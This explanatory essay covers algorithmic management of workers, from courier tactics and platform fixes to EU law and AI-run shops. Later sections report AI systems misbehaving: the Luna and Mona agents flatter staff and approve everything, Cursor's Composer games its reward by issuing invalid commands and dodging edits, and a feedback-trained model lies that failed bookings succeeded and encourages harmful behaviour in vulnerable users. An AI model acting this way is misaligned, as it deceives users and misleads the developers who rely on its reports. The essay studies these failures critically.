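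The same survey also included 74 workers who had recently become unemployed. A platform would similarly need to include couriers who had quit or been deactivated, since a survey sent through the app would miss them. The survey should also come from someone other than the platform, because couriers who were too afraid to complain may otherwise be too afraid to answer.

Protecting people's identities should reduce that fear. Stubben and Welch point out that some employees would never report without anonymity, for instance because their supervisor is part of the problem. Removing a courier's name isn't enough, because the platform can still identify them from the building and the time of delivery. An independent administrator could hold those details and publish only monthly totals for each building type. Complete anonymity would make it harder to check reports and to notice one person filing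 50 of them, so the administrator could instead verify that each person works for the platform and give them a code to use instead of a name.

The operator's records need protection too. One Amazon worker described managers hiding hours. Raji and colleagues cite a study of factory audits that missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. A platform could send a copy of each day's delivery log to an outside body, or send only a digital fingerprint, a short code that it calculates from the log. If anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match its fingerprint. This protects couriers against later changes, but exposing an early tap in the lobby would still require a second record.

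## What do employers, platforms and laws do with what workers reveal?

Good evidence that a deadline is too short helps couriers only if somebody changes the deadline. An operator that discovers a trick can fix the fault that made it worthwhile, or block the trick and leave the fault. Workers who expect the operator to leave the fault have reason to hide what they know, like the warehouse picker who kept quiet about a better order for the shelves. Whether they are right to expect this depends on company decisions that outsiders rarely see.

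In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed some of the people who make those decisions. Between July 2023 and April 2024, they held 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for a total of ten food and grocery delivery platforms, including machine learning engineers, data scientists, product managers and operations staff. Twelve still worked for a platform, and five had left within the previous two years. The study divides a platform's response into three stages: noticing what couriers do, deciding what kind of act it is ("framing"), and acting on it.

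### What platforms notice

Managers often discovered couriers' tactics by chance, and a problem could take a week or two to show up. They relied on oddities in the data, such as a courier completing implausibly many orders in a short time, an unexplained payment, or several customers making claims against the same courier. Some tactics became visible only after couriers across a market had adopted them and the platform's overall figures changed. Even then, managers often couldn't work out how the tactics worked.

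This kind of search is good at finding tactics that cost the platform money, but much less likely to find tactics that endanger the courier, such as running red lights to arrive on time. An operator that looks only for anomalies will learn more about loopholes in its payment rules than about deadlines that couriers can't meet safely.

One manager described a loophole in a delivery platform's payment rule. If a customer cancelled after the restaurant had cooked the meal, the platform still had to pay the restaurant. Couriers posed as customers, placed orders, collected the food and then cancelled. The restaurant kept the platform's payment and gave the courier a share. Abolishing the rule would have stopped this fraud, but honest restaurants would then have had to bear the cost when real customers changed their minds.

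### Gaming, fraud or protest

When managers noticed something, they usually checked first for a bug or a badly designed rule. They also compared records. For example, to find out whether a courier had been at a restaurant, they might ask the restaurant or check which mobile mast the courier's phone had used.

They then classified the act as gaming, fraud or industrial action. Gaming meant manipulating how the software assigned orders or set fees, for instance by faking a location. Fraud meant taking money for work not done, such as marking an order as delivered and keeping the food. Industrial action meant withdrawing labour together.

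The same act can fall into more than one category. Suppose 30 couriers near a shopping centre refuse every order for half an hour. The platform treats this as gaming if they hope the software will raise the fee, but it is a strike if they have announced demands. If they are protesting without having told anyone, managers may not recognise it as a protest. One manager said that without notice, the company might assume everybody had gone to a competitor that was paying more. The platform's records could show much the same drop in accepted orders in all three cases.

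Whether an action counts as gaming, fraud or a strike affects who deals with the couriers. Platforms have set up specialist teams to find and stop fraud, while a strike may lead to a meeting with the couriers' representatives. Managers thought that gaming was unfair to other couriers, that fraud cost the company refunds, and that strikes threatened its reputation more than its finances. One manager called the loss from a strike before Valentine's Day "peanuts", putting it at about "13k".

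A platform can also stop tolerating something that couriers have been doing for years. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 people knew about a lot of fraud and nobody cared, because the business was growing. Another said that a healthy business would have less than 1 per cent fraud. A courier could therefore lose an account for a trick that was tolerated when they learned it.

None of the three categories fits a courier who is making up for time that the system ignores. In the tower-block example, a courier who taps "delivered" in the lobby and then carries the meal upstairs has made a false record, and so has one who taps it and goes home with the food. A platform that classifies both as fraud will punish both and have no reason to find out how long the lift takes.

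### What the fixes repaired

The managers described many countermeasures. Some corrected a measure, but most closed an option that couriers had been using.

| What couriers did | Managers' category | Platform's response | What it repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused orders until the fee rose | Gaming | A ceiling on the fee | Nothing in the ordinary fee; it limits how far refusals can raise it |
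| Marked orders as delivered without handing them over | Fraud | A two-digit handover code | The record of deliveries, but not the deadline |
| Faked their location | Gaming | New versions of the app, and a planned code to scan at the restaurant | The record of where couriers are |
| Rented, swapped or duplicated accounts | Gaming | Regular face checks | The record of who is working |
| Stopped work together | Industrial action | Talks, and automatic measures to keep the service running | Possibly pay, if the talks succeeded |

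One platform capped the fee for an order at £45. If couriers kept refusing an order for more than 15 minutes, the platform told the customer that no riders were available. The manager who described this said the settings could differ between cities. Dasgupta and colleagues count the cap among the controls that limit what every courier can earn, including those who never tried to push fees up.

A lower ceiling on fees destroys more information. Suppose the software offers £5 for an order from a slow restaurant and adds £1 after each refusal. After four refusals the offer reaches £9, and a courier accepts. The extra £4 is a rough estimate of the pay a courier needs to accept the wait, and the platform could use it to raise the starting fee for that restaurant. A £45 ceiling wouldn't affect this, but with a £7 ceiling the meal would go undelivered and the platform would never learn what fee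 would have been enough.

The handover code is a better fix. A courier has to get the code from the customer and enter it in the app, which confirms that the meal has arrived. One manager recalled that about 2 per cent of orders had been marked as delivered without reaching the customer, and that wider use of the code had cut this to a tenth. The 2 per cent may include orders from customers who ate the meal and then claimed a refund. The code would discourage those customers too, so the fall doesn't show how many couriers had been lying.

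The code also takes couriers' time, which managers recognised as a drawback. If a platform with 100,000 orders a day used a code for every order, and each code took 20 seconds, couriers would spend about 556 hours a day on codes. If false deliveries fell from 2,000 to 200 a day, preventing each one would take about 18.5 minutes of couriers' time. A platform that pays by the order would not pay couriers for that time.

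In the tower block, such a code would stop couriers from tapping early in the lobby. The average recorded delay would rise from 3.6 minutes to the true 6. The operator's data would be more accurate, but the four in ten couriers who had been tapping early would get lateness penalties until the platform also corrected the deadline. The more accurate data would also give the platform much better evidence that the deadline is wrong, if anyone compared the buildings.

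Other responses punished couriers. One manager said the platform first sent the courier a message about what it had noticed, then a warning, then imposed a temporary block and finally a permanent one. Another manager's company blocked couriers for a couple of hours as soon as the software detected something suspicious, and couriers could lose their bonus after a few such mistakes. This manager said gaming and fraud fell remarkably.

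The rule was meant to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a trick earns £3 a shift, the software catches it one shift in ten, and being caught costs a £40 bonus. The penalty then averages £4 a shift, more than the trick earns. But if the software also wrongly flags one honest shift in a hundred, the rule costs honest couriers an average of 40p a shift, and they can recover a lost bonus only by appealing.

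Strikes were the one case in which managers spoke of asking couriers what was wrong. One said that no automated system could fix a strike, so the company had to understand what was happening. Another manager's company had a special team that talked to protesting couriers and looked for common ground. Platforms also prepared to keep operating without the strikers. When too few couriers were working, software could remove restaurants from the app so that customers didn't place orders that nobody would deliver. At least one company froze changes to its code during strikes, because a breakdown might have led to headlines that couriers had brought the platform down.

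Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit gaps in the system that controls them become its unpaid testers. Platforms find the gaps and close them, often with checks that apply to everyone. Strikes cost the platforms little money, but the study suggests they are more likely than secret workarounds to lead to talks and concessions. This supports the argument that workers need bargaining power more than a better feedback form.

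The study can't show how often platforms repair faults instead. The researchers asked about couriers' challenges to the system, so managers talked about defences. A manager who had quietly lengthened a deadline after reading complaints might not have thought to mention it. Ten of the 17 managers had their current or most recent platform job at the same company. Most people the researchers approached declined, and several participants came through personal contacts. The researchers had no company records to check what the managers said, and didn't interview couriers about the same events. Platforms do sometimes change the rule itself, as Meituan did when it lengthened deadlines after years of public and government pressure.

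### When workers have a say first

German employers need approval from the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before introducing a system that can monitor performance. Workers there can therefore influence a system before it starts collecting data, rather than only after they find a way around it.

Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024), in *Between control and participation*, studied one such system at a logistics company with more than 10,000 employees. Workers wore sensors for two weeks. Software used the data to identify movements such as walking, bending and lifting, and to calculate walking distances and waiting times. The researchers conducted 16 interviews, mostly with managers, engineers and data scientists, and spent two days on site, where they spoke informally to workers.

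After trials at four sites, the works councils and management agreed that taking part would be voluntary. Under the agreement, the company would use the data only anonymously, wouldn't measure anyone during breaks and wouldn't monitor individuals, although the software could have tracked workers in real time. Management also promised no job cuts.

These terms made it safer for workers to reveal what they knew. Before each round of measurement, engineers surveyed the workers about awkward workstations, faulty machines and waiting times, and used the answers to decide what to measure. The results led to suggestions for layouts with less walking, new packaging machines at bottlenecks, and racking that required less bending. Some of these changes would help both the company and the workers.

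Workers also had some power because they could spoil the data. Engineers reported that people who distrusted the measurements, or hadn't heard about them beforehand, left the sensors off, removed them from the measuring points or deliberately worked more slowly. Even under the agreement, workers called themselves "lab rats". Krzywdzinski and colleagues found that workers accepted the measurements mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, rather than because they understood the purpose.

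Once the company had its data, engineers and local managers interpreted the results and chose the improvements without involving the workers any further. This can lead to mistakes that a worker would have caught. Suppose the sensors show pickers taking a long route to one aisle. An engineer might redesign the route to save 40 metres, but a picker would know that the shorter route crosses the path of the forklifts.

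The agreement also left workers some reason to hold back. Krzywdzinski and colleagues write that management would eventually use the best sites' figures to set targets for the others. Anonymity protects a fast picker from a higher personal target, but it doesn't protect colleagues at another site from a higher one. The software did record how the best sites achieved their figures, though, so the others could copy their methods instead of just working faster.

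This was a fairly mild form of algorithmic management, because the software measured work but didn't assign it or discipline anyone. It is also a single case, in a country with unusually strong works councils. Managers at the software supplier couldn't point the researchers to any client that used the technology to give workers more influence.

An OECD experiment gave workers a say in the design of a management system. Milanez, in *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*, used a simulated system with workers at three German manufacturing firms. Changing its settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design to adopt, and agreed on one that they judged would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

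That is a weaker result than Aloisi and De Stefano's summary suggests. The participants judged a simulation, and nobody measured what happened after a firm installed the agreed system. The experiment shows that the two sides can find a design they both prefer, which matters because some critics expect their interests to conflict throughout. It didn't test whether a firm would keep to that design when orders rose. *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management* calls for trials with more participants and in other industries and countries.

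When a works council can veto a system, the employer has to give some weight to the burden on workers. Couriers have no such veto in most countries, so they depend more on what the law requires after the system is running.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers everyone who works through a digital labour platform, but some of its protections apply only to people with an employment relationship. It also helps people who are self-employed only on paper to claim employee status.

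Under Article 11, a courier can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, if the system significantly affects matters such as pay, access to work or the courier's account. When a platform restricts, suspends or closes an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

The courier, or a representative where national law or practice allows it, can then ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must send a precise, reasoned written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. That is much faster than the five months Mohammad Hotak waited for a ruling in Australia, but an independent tribunal decided his case, whereas under Article 11 the platform reviews its own decision.

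If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform has to correct it within two weeks or, if that isn't possible, pay adequate compensation. It also has to take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including, "if appropriate", changing the automated system or no longer using it. One courier's successful challenge can therefore lead to a change that protects others.

Article 10 requires platforms, even if no one requests it, to oversee their systems and to evaluate the effects of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed people's rights, they must take steps to prevent a repetition, including changing or stopping the system where appropriate. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, and the staff who oversee the system must have the authority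 to overrule it.

### One decision or the whole system

Both articles tie the duty to change the system to a legal standard, so they work well for faults that violate a recognised right. For example, if a platform's identity check keeps rejecting photographs of darker-skinned couriers, a single successful review could trigger the duty to prevent further cases. The evaluation every two years should also find the discrimination, even if nobody asks for a review.

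The tower-block deadline is a harder case, because the platform can truthfully reply that it applied its rule. If the rule doesn't infringe any right, that reply meets the platform's obligations under Article 11, and it can leave the deadline as it is. Even a hundred identical requests, each answered this way, wouldn't oblige the platform to change the rule.

Article 12 may help some of these couriers. It forbids platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts undue pressure on platform workers or endangers their safety or health. A courier could argue that a deadline that leaves no time for the lift does this. But self-employed couriers couldn't rely on the article, because it protects only people in an employment relationship. National authorities and courts will also have to decide how much pressure is undue.

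| Rule | What sets it off | What it can correct | Must the system change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive, Article 11 | A request from the worker or, where national rules allow, a representative | The decision under review | If the decision infringed the worker's rights and a change is appropriate |
| Directive, Article 10 | Oversight, with an evaluation at least every two years | A pattern of decisions | If there is a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of rights, and a change is appropriate |
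| Directive, Article 12 | Undue pressure on employed platform workers, or danger to them | How the platform uses the system | Yes, at least in how the platform uses it |
| Australia's unfair deactivation law | An application to the Fair Work Commission | One deactivation | No, the remedy is to restore the account and lost pay |
| German works council approval | A plan to introduce monitoring technology | The terms of use, before it starts | Only as far as the two sides agree |

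Workers' representatives could make the evaluation held every two years more useful by bringing pooled evidence, such as a list of refused appeals about lifts. The Directive makes this evidence easier to collect by requiring platforms to give the people who work for them a private way to contact one another, which platforms may not monitor. Representatives can also choose an expert to help them examine the system. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country has to pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate.

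Two years is still a long time between evaluations. Meituan's limit for a three-kilometre delivery fell by 22 minutes between 2016 and 2018. Evaluations at the start and end of that period would have recorded the drop only after riders had worked through all of it. Platforms can evaluate more often than required, for example whenever they retrain the model that sets deadlines.

California lawmakers also began with individual decisions. In 2025 they passed SB 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A later bill, SB 947, became law in September 2026.

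### Where European law stands

Only four of the 27 EU countries met the deadline for the Platform Work Directive: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. This count comes from the news site EUobserver, as reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the Directive into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

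In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted only three countries the day before the deadline, and Lithuania was not one of them. They reported that about half of the remaining 24 were debating legislation.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so in most cases a courier can't enforce it against a private platform until the country has passed its own law. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them live in countries that missed the deadline. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the Commission urged governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively". Some workers may even lose protections they already have. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting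 delivery* (2026) reports that unions warn other countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

Few national laws are in force, and those are new, so nobody can yet say how often a review leads a platform to change its software. Whether anyone can find out will depend partly on what platforms have to publish. If they report only how many decisions they reversed, the figures will have the same weaknesses as other reversal rates. It would be more useful if they reported how many reviews led to a rule change and what each change was.

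The Directive doesn't cover conventional jobs. In those jobs, the EU's AI Act treats some employment software as high-risk and requires oversight of it, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that some tools for managing workers fall outside the Act's definition of AI. For example, a formula that divides scans by hours can set a harmful target without any machine learning.

The European Commission plans to address conventional employment in a Quality Jobs Act. In July, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) listed algorithmic management among five priorities. Pape (2026) cautioned that month, in a briefing for the European Parliament called *Towards a quality jobs act*, that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas. The Commission planned to propose the law by the end of 2026 but had not done so at the end of November,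 although Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped for early December.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the Act to require employers to assess a system's risks before introducing it and throughout its use. They would also keep employers responsible for software they buy, while holding suppliers accountable for its flaws. Holding suppliers accountable could matter more than a right to appeal for the picker whose scanner records time spent on a torn label as idle, because only the supplier may be able to change how the software counts that time.

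## When the manager is a language model, does the signal change?

People managed by a language model can question its decisions in ordinary language and get an answer within seconds, whereas a warehouse picker can't ask a scanner why it counts time spent on a torn label as idle. Being able to ask should make faults easier to report. But the model can also settle a complaint on the spot, with an apology or a favour, and then nobody else might hear about it.

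### A shop managed by Luna

Luna, an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) built on Anthropic's Claude models, manages Andon Market, a boutique that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, and it runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company says that "for now" nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone (Fortune, 2026).

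Luna wrote an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker then came late to 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would come at about the fourth shift. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports Andon Labs' account that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, TechFeed reports. On one shift, the worker was alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.

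Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook but didn't recommend dismissal. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, while TechFeed describes it as only a spoken one. A researcher then pointed out that the worker had already had several formal talks, including a written warning. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

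Their review was hardly an independent check, because Andon Labs had steered Luna towards the result. Its question about fit suggested an answer, and its reminder about earlier warnings undercut the milder option Luna had chosen. The company's humans step in only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, which cites Time magazine, but tolerating a late employee was neither.

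Andon Labs later replayed the scenario three times on each of seven models. Four recommended dismissal every time, while GPT-5.6 Terra never did. In an extra test, GPT-4o, an older model known for flattering users, chose dismissal in 20 per cent of runs. If the replays included the company's prompts, they measured how readily a model follows hints as well as how strict it is. With only three runs per model, one that recommends dismissal half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of doing so in every run.

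### Who noticed the faults

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, managed by an agent named Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) repeats the company's stories about Mona's purchases. SUCCESS reports the pay difference at the San Francisco shop, and TechFeed reports most of the other faults in the table.

| Fault | Who noticed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Luna stopped applying its own attendance rule | Andon Labs | Luna found the handbook after a prompt |
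| Luna's first recommendation overlooked earlier warnings | A researcher at Andon Labs | Luna recommended dismissal |
| Luna wanted to hire a replacement without having reached any referee | Andon Labs | The company required a reference, and the applicant didn't get the job |
| Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove | Café staff | Staff explained why they couldn't cook them |
| Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Café staff, apparently | Staff started a "Hall of Shame" shelf for odd purchases |
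| Luna approved a seven-day working week, which may have broken state labour law | Not reported | Not reported |
| Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired | Not reported | Not reported |

None of the reports on these cases credits the model with finding its own fault. Luna did find fault with a worker, and changed the handbook after security cameras showed the employee checking a phone during a slow hour, according to SUCCESS.

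Café staff caught mistakes that they could recognise at once and that got in the way of their work, but it was the company that caught the manager's leniency, which made life easier for at least one worker. A worker who is often late has no reason to report that the manager tolerates it. Colleagues may know, but telling the manager could get that worker fired. After the dismissal, one shop worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that the former colleague had been unreliable.

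The same worker called it "the easiest job I've ever had" and was more concerned that Luna wasn't making money. He benefits from an undemanding manager, so he had little reason to invent that complaint, although he would lose his job if the shop closed. The accounts already show the loss. Ynetnews reports that the balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the loss at $62,000, possibly because it mistook the remaining balance for the amount lost. Staff can help explain why the shop is losing money. For example, Luna often reordered products that didn't sell, and the people on the shop floor see which ones.

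These faults don't fit easily into the three categories of case error, misspecified objective and conflict of interest. Andon Labs wanted a profit and told Luna to make one, so the objective was sound by the operator's standard, but Luna lost track of rules and bought the wrong things. An operator that took every complaint about a language model as evidence of a wrong objective would sometimes rewrite the instructions when the problem was the model's memory.

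A single dismissal at the shop can't show how often AI managers treat people unfairly. Even if half of all dismissals by such managers were unjustified, any one of them would have an even chance of being justified. The shop also had only three staff before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires. Their guaranteed pay makes it safer for them to speak than for couriers. Ynetnews reports that employees called working for an AI "nauseating" and "disgusting", which is hard to reconcile with the account of the worker who found it easy.

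Most of the evidence comes from a company that benefits from the attention. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents the dismissal as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss, while *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes the shop as having no clear purpose except marketing. Accounts also conflict on the facts. Stan reports that Luna gave the worker warnings for months, but TechFeed cites an earlier count by Andon Labs in which Luna and Mona gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals.

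The language model behind Luna, the manager, has also changed. In August, Stan wrote that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star wrote that it ran on Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December it ran on Claude Fable 5.2. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, talked to the staff about the fallout from the dismissal. Their experiences in August may not describe their current manager, so a complaint about a language model needs to be recorded with the version it concerns.

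### A manager that says yes

Conversation can convey knowledge that the operator's data would never contain. When café staff told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven. They replied that the eggs would probably explode. In two short messages, the staff had explained what was wrong with both the order and the proposed solution. A purchase record would have shown only that the café had bought 120 eggs. But Mona's suggestion sounded reasonable, and a less experienced barista might have tried it.

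The two agents were also very easy to persuade. They approved all 26 leave requests they received, according to TechFeed. The Hustle reports that Luna gave people days off even when the shop had to close, answered late arrivals with "no worries" and offered to lend an employee money. One possible cause is that developers train models partly to please the people who rate their answers.

If a manager approves everything, its approvals don't show whether a request was reasonable. Staff also have no need to appeal or look for a workaround. The shop could therefore produce few of the signals that couriers send because its manager is lenient, not because its rules are sound.

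Customers have talked AI shopkeepers into worse decisions. In its Project Vend experiment, Anthropic let a modified version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees goaded Claudius into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes a similar experiment in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where people quickly manipulated the AI that ran a vending machine. TechFeed reports that better tools later made the Project Vend shop more profitable, but that people could still manipulate it.

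Those customers had little at stake, and some were clearly enjoying themselves. Luna's staff seem to have got their favours simply by asking. Workers whose pay depended on an AI manager would have a stronger reason to learn which arguments work on it, and could share those arguments in a group chat, as couriers share tactics for choosing orders. The manager might then reward the most persuasive complaints rather than the most accurate ones.

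Individual exceptions can also hide a bad rule. Suppose a language model manages the couriers in the tower-block example, and 40 of the 100 who deliver there ask for more time. The model gives each of the 40 six extra minutes and marks the request as resolved. The other 60 don't ask and keep getting penalties for lateness. An operator that looks only at unresolved complaints will find none, although the standard deadline is still too short.

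As with appeals, the operator could notice this by recording which rule each favour concerns. The operator has to keep that record outside the model's memory, because the manager can lose a complaint just as it can lose a handbook it wrote.

There is less evidence about persuasion in the other direction, where a manager talks staff out of a justified complaint. A language model can produce a fluent defence of almost any rule, and a courier may drop a complaint about a deadline after getting a polite explanation. Transcripts would at least let an outsider check whether the explanation was true.

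An operator can also rerun a language model's decisions, which nobody can do with a human manager. Andon Labs did this when Luna was choosing a replacement for the dismissed worker. The models recommended hiring an applicant with several warning signs in all 21 replays, and treated frequent job changes as broad experience. When the company added a reminder of the dismissed worker's behaviour, the models chose to check references first in 18 of the 21.

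The same method could test whether complaints affect a manager's decisions. The operator would run a decision with and without the complaint and compare the results. It could also keep the facts the same and change the tone from polite to angry, to check whether the manager responds more to tone than to facts.

A model may accept a point and still not act on it. Luna couldn't reach any of the applicant's referees, yet it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as did 17 of the 21 replays. The applicant was turned away only because Andon Labs had made a reference compulsory. A worker who hears "you're right, I'll be more careful" from such a manager can't assume anything will change.

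Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, expects future AI managers to be too harsh rather than too lenient. He told the business magazine Inc., The Star's source, that developers increasingly train models to be "more ruthless" in following goals. Staff benefit from a lenient manager but would have good reason to report a harsh one, so their complaints would become a better guide to the manager's faults, provided they still felt safe making them.

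### Wikipedia's editors against ClueBot

Research on people whose work is judged by software offers a longer record than one shop does, though the best example is much older than today's language models. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a study that Jason Thatcher and four colleagues published in the journal MIS Quarterly in January 2026. They analysed weeks of public debate among Wikipedia's editors, developers and leaders over whether to approve ClueBot, a program that began removing vandalism from the site in 2010.

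ClueBot caught about 70 per cent of vandalism, but it sometimes removed honest edits. Editors couldn't change the program, but they took their objections to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee went back to the developers. The developers refined ClueBot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and error rates fell over time.

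The 70 per cent figure leaves out honest edits that the bot removed by mistake, which are the errors editors were most likely to notice. Suppose people make 1,000 edits, 100 of which are vandalism, and the bot removes 70 of those 100. If it also removes 1 per cent of the 900 honest edits, nine people have a reason to object. The vandals behind the 30 edits it missed will keep quiet, like the worker whose late arrivals Luna mostly let pass. Complaints from the people a system judges therefore show where it is too harsh much more readily than where it is too lenient. A developer who relied only on these complaints would keep loosening the rules, so somebody else has to look for the vandalism that gets through.

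Editors' objections also seem to concern rules more than individual cases. According to a survey of research on Wikipedia's bots, republished by HackerNoon, editors who deal with policing bots mainly question the norms the bots enforce, not the sanctions. Someone looking for a misspecified objective needs objections to the rules, but ordinary appeals procedures tend to reject them.

The ClueBot study follows a single approval process, so it can't show how much of the improvement the developers would have made without the objections. Wikipedia's editors were volunteers who argued in public before a committee with power over the bot, whereas a courier who complains to a platform risks losing income, usually complains in private and has no such committee.

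### People who label data for AI models

Data labellers are in a weaker position than Wikipedia's editors, although their work also involves judgement. They rate or correct material that developers use to train and test AI models, and often work through a contractor. Software assigns their tasks and may score their accuracy by mixing in test questions with known answers. Neither the ClueBot study nor the shop experiments cover data labellers, and it is unclear how often their objections to guidelines or scores reach the developers.

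Screening labellers with test questions can remove the people with the best objections. Suppose a bad guideline has made the official answer wrong on 10 of 100 test questions. A labeller who judges every question correctly scores 90, while one who follows the guideline without thinking scores 100. If the software drops everyone who scores below 95, it removes the labeller who could have explained what was wrong with the guideline.

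A developer could find wrong official answers without waiting for a complaint by grouping labellers' disagreements by question, as the delivery platform could group late orders by building. If 30 of 40 labellers who agree with the official answers elsewhere reject the same one, that answer needs checking. The developer has to check early, because labellers who need the work will learn to give the answers the software expects. The disagreement will then disappear from the data even though the guideline is still wrong.

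## Can worker signals enter training without being corrupted?

Labellers may learn to hide disagreements that could cost them work. If an operator trains a managing system to receive fewer complaints, the system can also learn to keep people quiet. Leaving false reports aside,

complaints per person = h × r

where h is the share of people who suffer a harm and r is the reporting rate. Suppose 10 per cent of couriers get impossible deadlines and 30 per cent of those couriers complain. The platform then receives 3 complaints per 100 couriers. Cutting the harm to about 3 per cent would bring this down to 1. So would a fall in the reporting rate to 10 per cent, with just as many couriers harmed as before.

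Lowering the reporting rate is often cheaper than reducing the harm. Longer deadlines may reduce the platform's sales, while moving the complaint form two screens deeper into the app costs almost nothing. Dispatch software that has no control over the form can still lower the reporting rate by changing who bears the harm. Suppose experienced couriers report half of their impossible deadlines and newcomers report one in 20. If the software moves 20 impossible deliveries from experienced couriers to newcomers, complaints about them fall from 10 to 1. This can happen without anyone planning it if training rewards the software for assignments that drew few complaints.

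### Training on users' reactions

The best evidence about this danger comes from chatbots and coding assistants that developers trained on users' reactions. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that received a high score, or reward.

The closest real case to complaint suppression is at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions,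 because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken commands as failures. It noticed the second because it was monitoring how often the model edited code, and it then changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating on real users than in a simulation, and that each trick shows developers a flaw to fix. But a trick reveals the flaw only if somebody tracks a measure the model isn't rewarded for. If dispatch software's score ignored cancelled orders, for example, the software could raise its score by cancelling orders it predicted would be late.

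In a randomised comparison, Composer's users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages after this kind of training. That drop alone could mean that the code was better or that users had fewer occasions to object. Composer's edits also survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, which suggests the code improved, although a model that avoided difficult edits could produce both results.

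The behaviour got much worse in an earlier experiment. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. About 128,000 opening prompts covered four settings: therapy-style conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the ratings, then began another round.

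In the booking setting, the tool failed with an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to prevent complaints by telling them that the booking had succeeded or asking whether they really wanted to travel.

In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none from these users.

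Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and talked users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but the researchers had designed the simulated users to reward it, so the results don't show how often it would happen with real people.

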